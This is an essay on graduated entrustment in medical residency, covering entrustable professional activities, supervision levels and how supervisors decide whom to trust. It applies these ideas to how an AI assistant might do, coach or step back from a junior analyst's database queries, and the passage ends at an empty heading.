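# Graduated entrustment as a model for how AI assistants should withdraw help

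## How doctors in training earn independence, and what an AI assistant might copy

Graduated entrustment is the practice of giving trainees more independence in steps, as their supervisors come to trust them with more of the work. Medical educators have made it unusually explicit, with lists of tasks, scales of supervision and committees that approve the larger steps. They define entrustment as a decision to let a person carry out a given activity under a stated amount of supervision. A surgeon who watches while a trainee closes a wound has made such a decision, as has a senior doctor who goes home for the night and leaves a trainee in charge of the ward with a number to ring. Developers of AI assistants must similarly decide when the assistant should do a task for someone, when it should help them do it, and when it should leave the task to them.

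In the United States, a resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training, and an attending is the senior doctor who supervises the resident. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the training programmes. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the attending is "ultimately responsible" for the patient, although every doctor involved shares in the responsibility. Residents work with what the ACGME calls conditional independence, meaning responsibility that grows in stages under defined oversight. The supervisor may be in the room, may be elsewhere but immediately available, or may only review the case afterwards.

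The historian of medicine Ludmerer (2014) writes in *Independence, supervision, and patient safety in residency training* that residents are typically the first to examine a new patient. They also write the orders and perform procedures, and colleagues call them first when something goes wrong.

### Why a trainee must at some point act alone

Ludmerer argues that every doctor will one day treat a patient alone for the first time, and that educators can only choose where this happens. It can happen in a teaching hospital, with a more senior doctor nearby, or later in practice, where the doctor's first patients may be harmed. A hospital that never let its residents act would protect its current patients but pass the risk on to the people those residents treat later.

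Supervisors can hamper a trainee's development by withholding responsibility too long, or endanger patients by handing it over carelessly, according to ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016) in *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*. Hospitals try to avoid both by increasing responsibility gradually, at a pace that differs a good deal between fields and also depends on local custom. In Ludmerer's account, residents in internal medicine or neurology may make decisions about very sick people in their second or third year, while surgical residents may wait until their final year, as chief residents, to perform certain major operations. He also thinks that community hospitals, where private doctors look after their own patients, often give residents too little responsibility, and that thinly staffed public hospitals can easily give them too much.

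The arrangement depends heavily on residents recognising when a case is beyond their ability and calling for help, because the supervisor is often out of sight. Ludmerer considers failing to call the most serious moral offence a resident can commit.

In *Four Fundamental Educational Principles* (2017), Ludmerer defends progressive independence by citing its intuitive appeal, the good opinion of generations of teachers and learners, and a psychological model in which people pass through five stages from novice to expert. None of these shows how having more or less independence affects the way doctors turn out.

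The argument also assumes that the supervisor eventually leaves, as happens in medicine. A person who uses an AI assistant at work may have one for the rest of their career. They may never have to work without it, or may have to only during an outage, in an examination, or in a meeting where someone asks them to explain the result.

### From time served to competence

For centuries doctors learned on the job as apprentices (ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes, 2017, *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities*). Most western governments began to regulate the profession in the nineteenth century, but specialist training stayed loose for much longer. In a lecture to Swiss educators, *History, present and future of CBME and EPA’s* (2021), the education researcher Olle ten Cate, of University Medical Center Utrecht, describes early twentieth-century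 specialist training as having no structure and unclear objectives. Later programmes were highly structured, but mostly by time, and a resident who completed the set number of years got the licence.

According to *A primer on entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, 2017), professional colleges grew uneasy with relying on time in post. Time in post is weak evidence that someone can do the work. From the 1990s, several countries adopted competency-based training, in which the standard is supposed to stay fixed while the time to reach it varies. These countries wrote frameworks of the qualities a doctor should have, such as medical expertise, communication and professionalism.

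Ten Cate (2016), in *Entrustment as Assessment*, reports that supervisors found it difficult to mark trainees on competency scales, and that the marks often did not translate into a judgement about whether the trainee could work unsupervised. An attending at the bedside is dealing with a particular resident, a patient and a procedure due to start, rather than with "professionalism" in general.

In 2005, ten Cate proposed assessing people against pieces of work, which he called entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An EPA is a unit of professional work that can be handed to a person once they are competent to do it. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the standard guide to the method, sets the threshold at competence to do the activity unsupervised. Examples in the ten Cate primer include managing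 a delivery with no signs of complications, and answering a nurse's night-time call to assess and stabilise a patient who is getting worse. An EPA is a piece of work, such as an appendectomy, whereas a competency is an ability a doctor has, such as communication.

The assessor then answers a question that clinicians already ask themselves, which ten Cate words as "Can we trust the trainee to execute EPA X without supervision?" Ten Cate also has the assessor give reasons for the answer. A yes means more than a good grade because it gives the trainee both the right and the duty to do the work. It also carries risk, since nobody can foresee everything the trainee will meet.

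Under this scheme, trainees earn independence one activity at a time. Carraccio, Lentz and Schumacher (2023), in *Dismantling Fixed Time, Variable Outcome Education*, give the example of a paediatric resident who can look after a healthy newborn with the supervisor out of the room but still needs the supervisor present for a child with a mental health disorder. Independence also comes in degrees, from observing an activity to supervising others in it. An ad hoc decision to grant independence covers the case at hand, while a summative decision, usually made by a committee, grants standing permission.

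Two decades into the competency movement, however, Carraccio and colleagues found that learners still moved from one stage to the next mainly because time had passed, and that only the few with glaring deficiencies failed to graduate. They blame, among other things, trainees' debts, the cost of extra training and the threat of legal appeals. But Dutch programmes that combined EPAs with flexible timing shortened training by about three months for most residents.

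In the United States, the ACGME's current requirements still list a resident's year of training among the grounds for assigning clinical duties, along with ability, patient safety and the severity of the illness. In September 2026 the ACGME posted a draft revision that drops the year and refers to "assessments of resident ability". The revision would take effect in July 2028 and would keep the annual judgement on whether each resident is ready for the next year of the programme.

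### Doing, coaching and stepping back

An assistant can respond to a request in three ways. It can do the task, coach the person through it, or step back and stay available. Suppose someone wants to send a letter in French. An assistant that does the task writes the letter. One that coaches asks for a draft and points out that a verb is in the wrong tense. One that steps back lets the person write and send the letter, and answers any questions they ask.

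Doing the task is usually quickest, and often it is all the person wants. The worry is about what happens to the person's own ability when it becomes the habit. Medical writers have settled on a pair of words for this, and Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define both. Deskilling is the loss of a skill once held. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill, because something else did the work through which the person would have learned it. (They add mis-skilling, where a learner picks up the AI's errors.)

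Never-skilling is the harder of the two to notice, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) describe a plausible case in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*. Medical students increasingly train in clinics where AI software drafts the patient's note during the visit. These students may never practise turning a patient's story into an assessment and a plan, which is much of clinical reasoning.

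*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven. A doctor with decades of general experience may know little about one particular condition, and is then close to a novice. Never-skilling can therefore threaten experienced doctors as well as beginners. This fits with EPAs, which treat readiness as specific to a person and a task. An assistant that sorted its users into "beginners" and "experts" would miss these gaps in an experienced doctor's knowledge.

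In this analogy, the assistant corresponds to the attending and the user to the resident. The kind of task the user brings corresponds to the EPA, and whoever depends on the result, often the user, corresponds to the patient. Doing the task for the user is like the attending operating while the resident watches. Coaching is like supervising in the room, and stepping back is like letting the resident work alone while staying within reach. Choosing among these for a single request resembles an ad hoc entrustment.

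The analogy between an attending doctor and an AI assistant is loose in places. An attending is accountable for a patient's care, while an assistant isn't accountable for anything. This is partly why *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a 2026 review, rules out AI as a clinical supervisor altogether. It argues that supervision requires ethical responsibility and legal accountability as well as judgement in context. The objection is strong for patient care but weaker for a letter in French, which the user would be responsible for anyway. Residents have also joined a programme designed to train them, whereas someone who opens an assistant at work may not want to learn anything and can go elsewhere if it declines to do the job.

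### The reverse use: deciding how far to trust the AI

Most writers who apply entrustment to AI put the AI tool, rather than its user, in the resident's place and ask how much supervision the tool needs from people. In the best-known example, *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2025), including ten Cate, discuss tools that screen medical school applications or assess the quality of teachers' feedback. They propose judging each tool, for each task, on its ability (accuracy), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), and then placing it on an entrustment scale made for AI.

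*SCALES-AI*, a preprint on the teaching of emergency medicine, turns the same idea into a rubric. It adds equity to the three qualities and rates tools from 0 to 5, from "not appropriate" to full autonomy for low-stakes tasks. The rating determines how closely people supervise the tool and how often they audit it, and tools are rated again after a change of model, prompt or guideline. The scale covers only educational uses, not clinical ones, and rates tools "rather than trainees or faculty". Patil and colleagues have since offered a six-level scheme, ordered by how much damage an unreviewed error would do.

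Patil and colleagues also recognise limits to applying entrustment to AI tools. Trust in a trainee grows because the trainee learns from correction and is morally accountable for the outcome. They argue that neither is true of an AI tool, and that an update may make the tool worse without warning. For any activity done with AI, they therefore separate the decision to trust the learner who uses the tool from the decision to trust the tool with the function, and their levels address only the second.

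People who confuse a scale for tools with a scale for people will draw the wrong conclusion from progress in AI. A more accurate model is given more autonomy on a scale for tools, and so does more of the work, but this doesn't follow on a scale for people. An attending lets the resident operate even though the attending is nearly always better at the operation. Similarly, an assistant that could complete a task perfectly may still have good reason to coach or step back, depending on how ready the person is and what they would gain from doing it themselves.

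Whether the clinical methods can guide an assistant in making that choice depends on two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that someone who has watched a person work can tell what that person will manage alone. If attendings who see residents face to face for weeks cannot do this reliably, an assistant with only a few typed messages has little to copy.

The other is about whether stepping back does more good than harm, counting both the current task and everything the person does later. Medicine has often argued this point without data. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, summarises a commentary that urged regulators to compare different models of graded autonomy before imposing one standard on "conjecture alone". The commentary called for shorter-term evaluations of residents' current competence and studies of how future patients fare under doctors who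 trained in different ways. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does without the assistant.

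## Activities and levels of supervision

A supervisor deciding how much to help must first settle which piece of work the decision covers. In clinical training, that piece of work is the entrustable professional activity (EPA). Ten Cate and Taylor (2020) set out what qualifies as one in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*.

Their guide lists eleven conditions for an entrustable professional activity (EPA), some of which overlap. The work must have a clear beginning and end, and one person must be able to carry it through to a defined clinical result. A supervisor must be able to watch the trainee do it and measure the outcome. The work must matter to the profession, require training, and be restricted to qualified people. It should draw on several kinds of ability at once and overlap little with the other EPAs on the programme's list.

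Ten Cate and Taylor also offer a shorter test, which is that the work "does not have to be checked again". A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and records it, with nobody repeating the measurement, has made a small but real contribution to care. A medical student's ranking of possible diagnoses does not contribute in this way if a supervisor always reviews it before anyone acts on it. Ten Cate and Taylor call that a sandbox activity, excellent as an exercise.

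The activity must also be one that the trainee was once not allowed to do alone. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* rejects "conducting a literature review" because nobody needs permission to read papers. This condition is a problem for the analogy with AI, because most of what people bring to an assistant is work they were always free to do alone.

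### Activities, competencies and single tasks

Educators mix up EPAs and competencies so often that ten Cate and Taylor apologise for not having explained the difference better. Their example is cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. Surgeons who call it a competency mean the ability to perform it, but that could be manual skill, judgement about when to operate, or skill in discussing with the patient whether the operation is needed.

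Programmes link activities to competencies in a grid. In ten Cate and Taylor's sample grid, asking a family about organ donation requires communication, and medical expertise is useful but not necessary. Taking blood requires both.

Residency programmes in the United States also report milestones, which are competency ratings, for every resident. *From Competence to Mastery*, a 2026 commentary on the training of neurologists, discusses the complaint that milestones can document component skills without showing that a trainee can combine them safely when working alone. The American Board of Surgery's *Frequently Asked Questions about EPAs* tells programmes to keep their milestones and use EPA ratings to inform the milestone ratings.

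An EPA also differs from a single task. Ten Cate and Taylor want EPA titles in the plural, such as "Assessing patients using echocardiography" instead of "Assess a patient", because a formal decision covers all future patients. A single heart scan is one instance of the activity, and letting a resident do it alone is an ad hoc decision about that scan.

### Units that are too broad or too narrow

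*Curriculum development for the workplace* rejects some proposed EPAs as too broad, including "Care for acute or new patients". A resident might be able to treat a chest infection safely but not a stroke. Signing off the whole activity would let the resident treat both without supervision, while refusing would needlessly keep the resident from treating chest infections alone. At the extreme, if a whole specialty were a single activity, there would be one decision at the end of training, and responsibility would no longer be handed over gradually.

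Measuring blood pressure has the opposite problem. It can serve as a first EPA for a new student, but a programme that divided all its work into tasks this small would have hundreds of them, and permission to do any one would mean little. The guide recommends not much more than ten formal decisions per trainee per year. Published lists range from between five and eight activities for a two-and-a-half-year physician assistant course to 76 for a three-year family medicine residency.

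University Medical Center Utrecht combined small tasks into one activity called "Routine check-up of the stable adult patient". The student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level, explains each step to the patient and reports the results to the team. The activity covers only patients aged 18 or over whose circulation is stable, and the student's permission to perform it lapses after a year without practice.

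Some important things doctors do are not separate units of work that a supervisor can hand over. Recognising child abuse, for example, is part of examining any child.

### The five levels and their variants

Once the activity is fixed, the supervisor chooses a level. At level 1 the trainee may only watch. At level 2 the trainee does the work with the supervisor in the room. At level 3 the supervisor is elsewhere but can come quickly. Educators call level 4 unsupervised practice, although a supervisor still keeps some oversight from a distance. At level 5 the trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

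A level applies to one trainee in one activity, and it can also depend on the setting. An obstetric resident who has reached level 4 for complex deliveries in a general hospital may need to work at level 2 or 3 for a while after moving to a specialist centre, where all the cases are hard.

Medical students are expected to reach level 3 in their core activities by the end of medical school, so nearly all their progress on the five-point scale falls within levels 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues therefore split those two levels. At 2a the student and supervisor do the work together, and at 2b the student does it alone while the supervisor stands ready to step in. At 3a the supervisor is close by and rechecks every finding, and at 3b only the key ones. At 3c the supervisor reviews the findings but may be available only by phone. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health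 education and consultation* presents an occupational therapy version that also splits level 1, separating trainees who may watch from those who may not.

Surgeons have their own scales. The Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation (O-SCORE) has five points, which its developers worded the way surgeons talk. The Zwisch scale has four levels, which describe what the attending did during the operation. At the "show and tell" level, according to the review *Evidence in surgical training*, the attending performs the key parts and narrates them. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons in the United States, also uses four levels.

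| Scale | Points | Lowest | Highest | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Cate's levels | 5 | May observe | May supervise juniors | Supervision the trainee should have from now on |
| O-SCORE | 5 | "I had to do" | "I did not need to be there" | Help the trainee needed in the case just finished |
| Zwisch | 4 | "Show and tell" | "Supervision only" | Help the attending gave in the case just finished |
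| American Board of Surgery | 4 | "Limited participation" | "Practice ready" | Entrustment the attending would grant next time |

The Board describes each level by behaviour an attending can see. For gallbladder surgery, one marker is the "critical view of safety", a check of the anatomy before the surgeon cuts anything. A resident at direct supervision can explain the view but can't reliably obtain it. A resident at indirect supervision obtains it in routine cases, and a practice-ready resident can do the operation in essentially all patients. The American Board of Surgery's *ABS GS EPA Speakers Bureau Grand Rounds* (2024) shows a pilot version of the scale with a fifth level, "Can Teach Others", which the current scale lacks.

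None of these scales directly measures how good the work was. Surgeons who use the Zwisch scale through a phone app called SIMPL rate performance separately, as *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration and assessment of performance* describes, and they also record how hard the case was. The app can therefore show that a resident did a mediocre job without help.

The wording also fits some specialties badly. Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, point out that anaesthesia supervisors in Canada and the United States must by law be present during a case, so "I did not need to be there" is an awkward rating for them to give. In internal medicine, the attending is often absent anyway.

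### Reporting help and granting permission

A retrospective rating records the help given in a case just seen, and a prospective rating specifies the supervision needed next time. Van Enk and ten Cate explain the difference using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between utterances that report something and utterances that do something. "The meeting began at nine" is a report, which can be true or false. Saying "I declare this meeting open" opens the meeting when the chair says it.

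A tick beside "active help" on the Zwisch scale is a report that the attending gave active help, which is either true or false. When a competency committee records that a resident needs only distant supervision from then on, it changes what the resident may do. The committee's entry can't be false in the way a report can, but it can fail to take effect. For example, van Enk and ten Cate note that other departments and hospitals do not always recognise Dutch trainees' EPAs.

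A single supervisor's forward-looking rating falls between the two. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend the wording "I suggest this trainee is ready for supervision at level x". This is a recommendation based on a prediction that may be wrong. It becomes a standing permission only when someone with the authority to grant one acts on it.

Even an accurate report of supervision may reveal little about the trainee. An attending may have taken over because the operating list was running late, or may say "I did not need to be there" only because the night turned out to be quiet. *Reframing the O-SCORE as a Retrospective Supervision Scale Using Validity Theory* (Tavares et al., 2022) argues that O-SCORE ratings capture how the attending experienced one case and imply nothing about the next one. The paper therefore objects to the name "entrustability scales", which Rekman and colleagues gave this family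 of instruments in *Entrustability Scales Outlining Their Usefulness* (2016), and proposes "retrospective supervision scales" instead.

Raters do seem to get confused about whether they are judging past or future supervision. Anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand answer the question "What level of supervision does the trainee require for THIS case overall?" The capitalised "THIS" points to the case just finished, but the present tense can be read as asking about future cases. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* suggests that some trainees answered about the past and their supervisors about the future, which could explain part of the disagreement between their ratings.

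Something similar may be happening in American surgery. The American Board of Surgery defines its levels by what the attending would grant "the next time". Wisconsin Surgery, a university department, has collected more than 10,000 faculty ratings through its own app since 2018. It uses the same four labels but describes them as the level the trainee "demonstrated". Two attendings could therefore follow their instructions and still label the same operation differently. The occupational therapy form is harder to misread because its question begins "If you were to supervise this trainee again".

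### A junior analyst and her queries

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a junior analyst at an online shop. Colleagues ask her questions such as how many orders came in last week, or which customers stopped buying after a price rise. She finds the answers by writing queries to the company's database. Queries are short instructions, usually in a language called SQL, that select, combine and add up records. She could instead ask an AI assistant to write the query.

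A faulty query often runs without any error message. For example, if some orders went out in two parcels, a query that joins the orders table to the deliveries table can count those orders twice. The resulting revenue figure will look ordinary, and somebody in finance may use it.

"Writing database queries" is too broad to be one activity, for the same reason as "Care for acute or new patients". Counting last week's orders and deleting a customer's records are both done with queries, and a person may be ready for one long before the other. Writing the line that keeps only last week's orders is too narrow, since nobody hands over a line. Understanding how the tables fit together is a competency. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, written for residents in medical physics, advises that each EPA should stand alone and overlap little with the others. Divided on that principle, the analyst's work might come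 out as four activities:

1. Reporting counts and totals from a single table.
2. Answering business questions from several tables combined.
3. Maintaining scheduled reports, whose queries run every night with nobody watching.
4. Changing records in the live database.

Checking whether a result is plausible doesn't get its own entry. Like recognising child abuse, it belongs inside the others.

These activities meet most of the conditions for an EPA. Each has a beginning and an end, and each produces something that another person relies on. They fit less well with the condition that people need permission to do the work alone. The fourth activity clearly meets it, because companies commonly restrict who may alter live records. It is also the most like surgery, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. But the analyst could probably run a simple count on her first morning without asking anyone,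 which makes the first activity similar to the literature review. The count stays on the list because a colleague will use the number without checking it.

Ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing an EPA under eight headings, which are useful for the second activity. Under its title, the specification would say that the work starts with clarifying the question, such as what the sales team means by an "active customer", and ends when the analyst sends the answer. A limitation might exclude figures meant for investors. The risks would include the double counting above, and the relevant competencies would include communication as well as technical knowledge. Before anyone considered letting her work alone, she might need to have written ten such queries that a senior analyst had reviewed, and those reviews would supply the evidence. The description would also state the level expected by a certain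 month, perhaps level 3 by the third. Finally, it would set an expiry date. The permission might lapse after six months without practice, or sooner if engineers reorganise the tables, which for an analyst is much like the obstetric resident's new hospital.

### What the assistant does at each level

The five levels translate into assistant behaviour roughly as follows.

| Level | The analyst | The assistant |
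|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Reads along and asks questions | Writes the query and explains each step |
| 2. Direct supervision | Writes the query | Follows each line, asks questions, and points out mistakes before she runs it |
| 3. Indirect supervision | Writes and runs the query by herself | Answers when she asks, and checks the query before the answer goes out |
| 4. Unsupervised | Writes, runs and sends | Checks nothing unless she asks |
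| 5. Supervise others | Checks queries written by a colleague or an AI | Holds back its own opinion until she has given hers |

Level 1 is a form of doing the task, level 2 is coaching, and levels 3 and 4 are two ways of stepping back.

Level 1 also depends on the analyst, who has to read the assistant's explanation. *Understanding students' participation in physiotherapy and nursing work settings* describes a nurse who explained aloud what each medicine did as she gave it, then talked through the steps of stoma care while her student watched. An analyst who copies the assistant's query without reading the explanation hasn't observed anything. The assistant could give two people the same text, and only the one who read the explanation would be at level 1.

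In an example of level 2 from the same study, a physiotherapist asked her student whether the patient's leg was fully extended. When the student said nothing, she asked how they could extend it further. Similarly, an assistant that sees the analyst about to combine orders with deliveries could ask how many rows an order with two parcels will produce. This works only if the assistant can see the query as the analyst writes it. An assistant built into her editor can, but one in a chat window sees only what she pastes in, often after she has already run the query.

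Levels 2 to 4 depend on how far away the supervisor is, which is the hardest part of the scale to apply to an AI assistant. Software answers within seconds at any hour, so levels 3 and 4 would be the same if availability were the test. The students' version of the scale transfers better because its steps within level 3 depend partly on how much the supervisor rechecks. An assistant can check the whole query, check only the joins between tables, or look the query over after she has finished. The table above therefore separates level 3 from level 4 by whether the assistant routinely checks her work before a colleague relies on it.

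Supervisors also vary what they do within a level. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* identified eight things that attendings did with residents on hospital wards, including going along to the bedside, correcting the resident's orders and taking over the lead in a meeting. One was helping with hospital bureaucracy to get a patient access to tests. The analyst faces similar obstacles, such as expired passwords and connection errors. An assistant could fix these for her, even at level 4, because they have little to do with the skill she is trying to learn.

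In medicine, permission to supervise others (level 5) comes last. The American Board of Surgery lets chief residents rate their juniors only if the chief residents have trained as assessors and reached the highest levels themselves. Their ratings only supplement those of the faculty. Some educators go further and treat supervision as an activity in its own right. *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees* justifies this on the grounds that a bad teacher can pass errors on to many future doctors.

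AI can reverse this order. An analyst who asks it for a finished query in her first week, and is then responsible for whether the query is right, is doing level 5 work before she has done any at level 2. Whether that matters depends on whether people can learn to check queries without first learning to write them. Perhaps they partly can, since she could compare the total with last month's report without knowing any SQL. But she wouldn't think to look for double counting unless she knew that orders can have two parcels and that combining tables can duplicate rows. Being the last person to see the query does not by itself qualify her to supervise the AI.

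The translated scale also leaves out permission. When an attending chooses level 2, the resident may not operate alone. An assistant that chooses a level decides only how much help it will give. The company gives the analyst her login and decides whether she may change live records, and she can move herself to level 4 by closing the window or back to level 1 by opening a different assistant. The translated levels are therefore closer to the Zwisch scale, except that the amount of help is chosen in advance instead of recorded afterwards.

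An assistant can easily record the level of supervision afterwards, because the conversation shows who wrote which line. But this record has the usual weaknesses of a retrospective rating. If the assistant wrote an entire query for an analyst, the record doesn't show whether she was unable to write it or had a meeting in five minutes.

### Someone who only wants the answer

Suppose that a sales manager at the same company asks the assistant for last quarter's returns by region. He has a meeting soon and never intends to write a query himself. Like a surgeon's patient, he isn't expected to learn the procedure. Level 1 doesn't fit him, even though the assistant does the work, because that level is the first step for someone who will later do the work, and he would skip the explanation that defines it.

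The clinical model offers a partial answer, because it doesn't require every doctor to do everything. *Curriculum development for the workplace* separates core activities, which everyone on a programme must master, from elective ones. Ten Cate and Taylor add that a qualified doctor who has let an activity lapse may leave it outside their practice. By that reasoning, queries are a core activity for the analyst but not for the manager, so the assistant should give the manager his figures.

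In medicine, the profession draws up the list of core activities, but an assistant has only what the user or the employer has told it. A job title is a poor guide to which activities are core for a particular user. A manager may be hoping to move into data work, and an analyst may be leaving for a job in marketing next month.

The analyst can also have the manager's problem. At ten to five, with finance waiting, she asks for a query that combines three tables and says she just wants it done. The activity is core to her job and she is at level 2. An attending would consider both the case and the resident, and might well take over, as attendings do when the operating list is running late. The resident's level would stay the same, and the resident would operate again the next week. The assistant can likewise write the query this once. This becomes a problem if she is always short of time, but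 whether an assistant may then withhold help she has plainly asked for is a separate and harder question.

The scale has no entry for work done purely as a service. Developers who adapt it for an assistant would need to add one and keep it separate from level 1 in any record of the analyst's progress, because queries the assistant wrote when she was in a hurry don't show what she could have written herself.

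## How supervisors decide whom to trust

An attending makes ad hoc decisions about supervision many times in a shift, usually within seconds. A competence committee makes summative decisions every few months, after reviewing each resident's records. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, compare a summative decision to a licence to practise a single EPA. They consider a mistaken ad hoc decision less serious because the supervisor can decide differently the next day. A later decision can correct the mistake for the trainee, but the patient may already have been harmed.

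### A decision during a shift

Suppose a resident in an emergency department wants to do a lumbar puncture, which means passing a needle between two vertebrae to collect spinal fluid. The attending watched her do two without trouble last week. He asks how she will do this one, and she describes her plan and says she will call him if her second attempt fails. The patient is calm and has no bleeding disorder, and the attending will be at a desk nearby. He tells her to go ahead, which puts her at level 3 for this patient, and he looks in afterwards. If the patient took blood thinners, or a road accident had just filled the department, he might stand beside her or do it himself, even though her skill would be the same.

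Supervisors generally deal with doubts about a trainee by checking more. *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* describes an emergency physician supervising a resident who is new to him and trained in another specialty. The physician follows up with the patient much sooner and more thoroughly than he would if he knew the resident.

### A decision by a committee

The American Board of Surgery gives committees a worksheet for their summative decisions. For example, a committee might be judging a third-year resident's care of patients with gallbladder disease. For six months, her attendings have rated individual cases on short forms that the Board calls microassessments, with separate ratings for her work before, during and after the operation. For each phase, the worksheet records how many ratings she received and how many attendings gave them. The committee picks a level for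 each phase and then one for the whole activity. The overall level need not be an average, because the committee may also consider anything else it knows about her.

If nobody has rated a resident on an activity in the past six months, the committee enters a zero and repeats her last level. A first-year resident without ratings gets no level. Repeating the level saves work, but it means a resident can keep her level in an operation she hasn't done since the last meeting.

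Even when a resident has recent formal permission to work alone, supervisors may still decide for themselves whether to allow it. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) reports a survey and interviews of teachers in Dutch obstetrics and gynaecology programmes, which had been formally entrusting residents for more than a decade and had 74 activities on their list. The 12 doctors interviewed valued the formal decisions mainly for feedback. To decide whether a resident could work alone, they tended to prefer their own judgement on the day, because they could reverse it. One said that colleagues might see the permission on paper and still think, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient." Of the 54 programme directors who answered the survey, 59% disagreed that a resident with permission for every activity was therefore a competent gynaecologist. Some of them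 thought the decisions paid too little attention to communication and collaboration.

### What supervisors take into account

As the lumbar puncture example shows, an ad hoc decision depends on the trainee, the task, the setting, and how well the supervisor and trainee know each other. It also depends on the supervisor. Some attendings trust readily, while the type that *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* calls "the loner" takes complete control even when the risk is low. A summative decision should depend much less on the supervisor and the setting, because it has to hold on other days and with other attendings.

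Supervisors and trainees disagree about which of these factors matter most. In *Factors Influencing the Entrustment of Resident Operative Autonomy*, Senders, Brady and colleagues (2021) asked 60 attendings and 38 residents in one American surgical programme what kept residents from having more independence. Both groups often named the difficulty of the operation. But 72% of attendings named residents' skill, compared with 32% of residents, and 58% of residents named attendings' lack of confidence, compared with 17% of attendings. Attendings also thought they gave more independence than residents thought they received. Nobody observed the operations, so the survey can't show who was right.

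Both groups agreed that residents get more independence from attendings they have spent more time with. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three grounds for trust that a supervisor may have at different points. Presumptive trust relies on credentials alone, and initial trust on first impressions. Grounded trust needs accumulated evidence, which a summative decision is supposed to rest on.

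Supervisors who have little experience of a trainee can rely on the trainee's reputation. When the Dutch directors were asked for the three most important factors in letting a resident work independently, 81% chose colleagues' experience with the resident, and only 56% chose their own. Colleagues have often seen more of a trainee than any one supervisor has. But Kleijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which examiners who already had several credible sources about a trainee still changed their marks after hearing one anecdote.

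### The qualities of a trustworthy trainee

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, studied how supervisors assess trainees on the job. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours, then conducted 36 long interviews, using video scenes to draw out the interviewees' reasoning. Supervisors looked for knowledge and skill, awareness of one's own limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. Only the first of these concerns the ability to do the task. Supervisors also judged trainees partly by the language the trainees used.

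Later researchers produced lists of between three and 24 qualities. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, drew on 13 publications and grouped the qualities under five headings:

- Agency is acting without being prompted, for example by proposing a treatment plan or warning of a problem before it happens.
- Reliability is doing careful work consistently and finishing what one has promised to do.
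- Integrity is honesty, together with putting the patient's interests first.
- Capability is being able to do the particular task, including when circumstances change.
- Humility is recognising one's limits, asking for help and learning from correction.

Agency was the new category. It appeared in several of the studies, but nobody had listed it separately. Kleijer and colleagues point out that it can seem to conflict with humility, because the trainee has to take the initiative and also know when to stop and ask.

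The evidence for the list comes mostly from interviews with supervisors, and ten Cate and Chen chose the studies they thought most important. The list therefore describes what supervisors look for, which may differ from what keeps patients safe. Ten Cate and Chen advise against turning the five headings into a scoring form, since raters who don't understand the underlying ideas may misuse it.

### Why asking for help counts for so much

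Ten Cate and Chen repeat what a clinician told Kennedy's team about a trainee he trusted: "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks". Gin and colleagues argue that asking for help matters more in clinical training than in most relationships of trust, because a supervisor who is asked can still step in.

A trainee who asks for help when she needs it can be safer than a more skilled one who doesn't. Suppose two residents each see 100 patients while an attending is nearby. The first can manage 80 of them alone and calls the attending for 18 of the other 20, so she treats two patients she can't manage without help. The second can manage 95 alone but calls for only one of the other five, so she treats four. If the attending couldn't be reached, those numbers would rise to 20 and five, and the more skilled resident would be much safer, so asking makes up for missing skill only when someone is available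 to help.

The less skilled resident interrupts the attending at least 18 times, and more if she also calls about patients she could have managed. But the attending can be fairly confident that things are going well when she doesn't call, and can infer little from the other resident's silence.

This argument is about how supervision works, and Gin and colleagues give no figures for patient harm. It also assumes that trainees will report the problems they recognise, but trainees often have reasons not to. *Preserving Professional Credibility*, a study of 124 members of teaching teams in three Canadian hospitals, found that trainees thought frequent or inappropriate requests for help would damage their standing. To protect it, they worked out a plan before asking, chose whom to ask and waited for a good moment. Working out a plan first is probably good for learning, but waiting to ask can delay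 care.

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'*, say trainees are reluctant to ask for help because they want to be doctors who cope alone, and because they face heavy workloads and constant evaluation. They suggest that supervisors involve trainees when asking a colleague for help. Supervisors can also encourage calls by saying clearly when they expect one, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn at work. Mentioning how busy they are or complaining about earlier calls discourages new ones, though perhaps only when the trainee isn't sure whether the problem justifies a call.

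### How much evidence committees want

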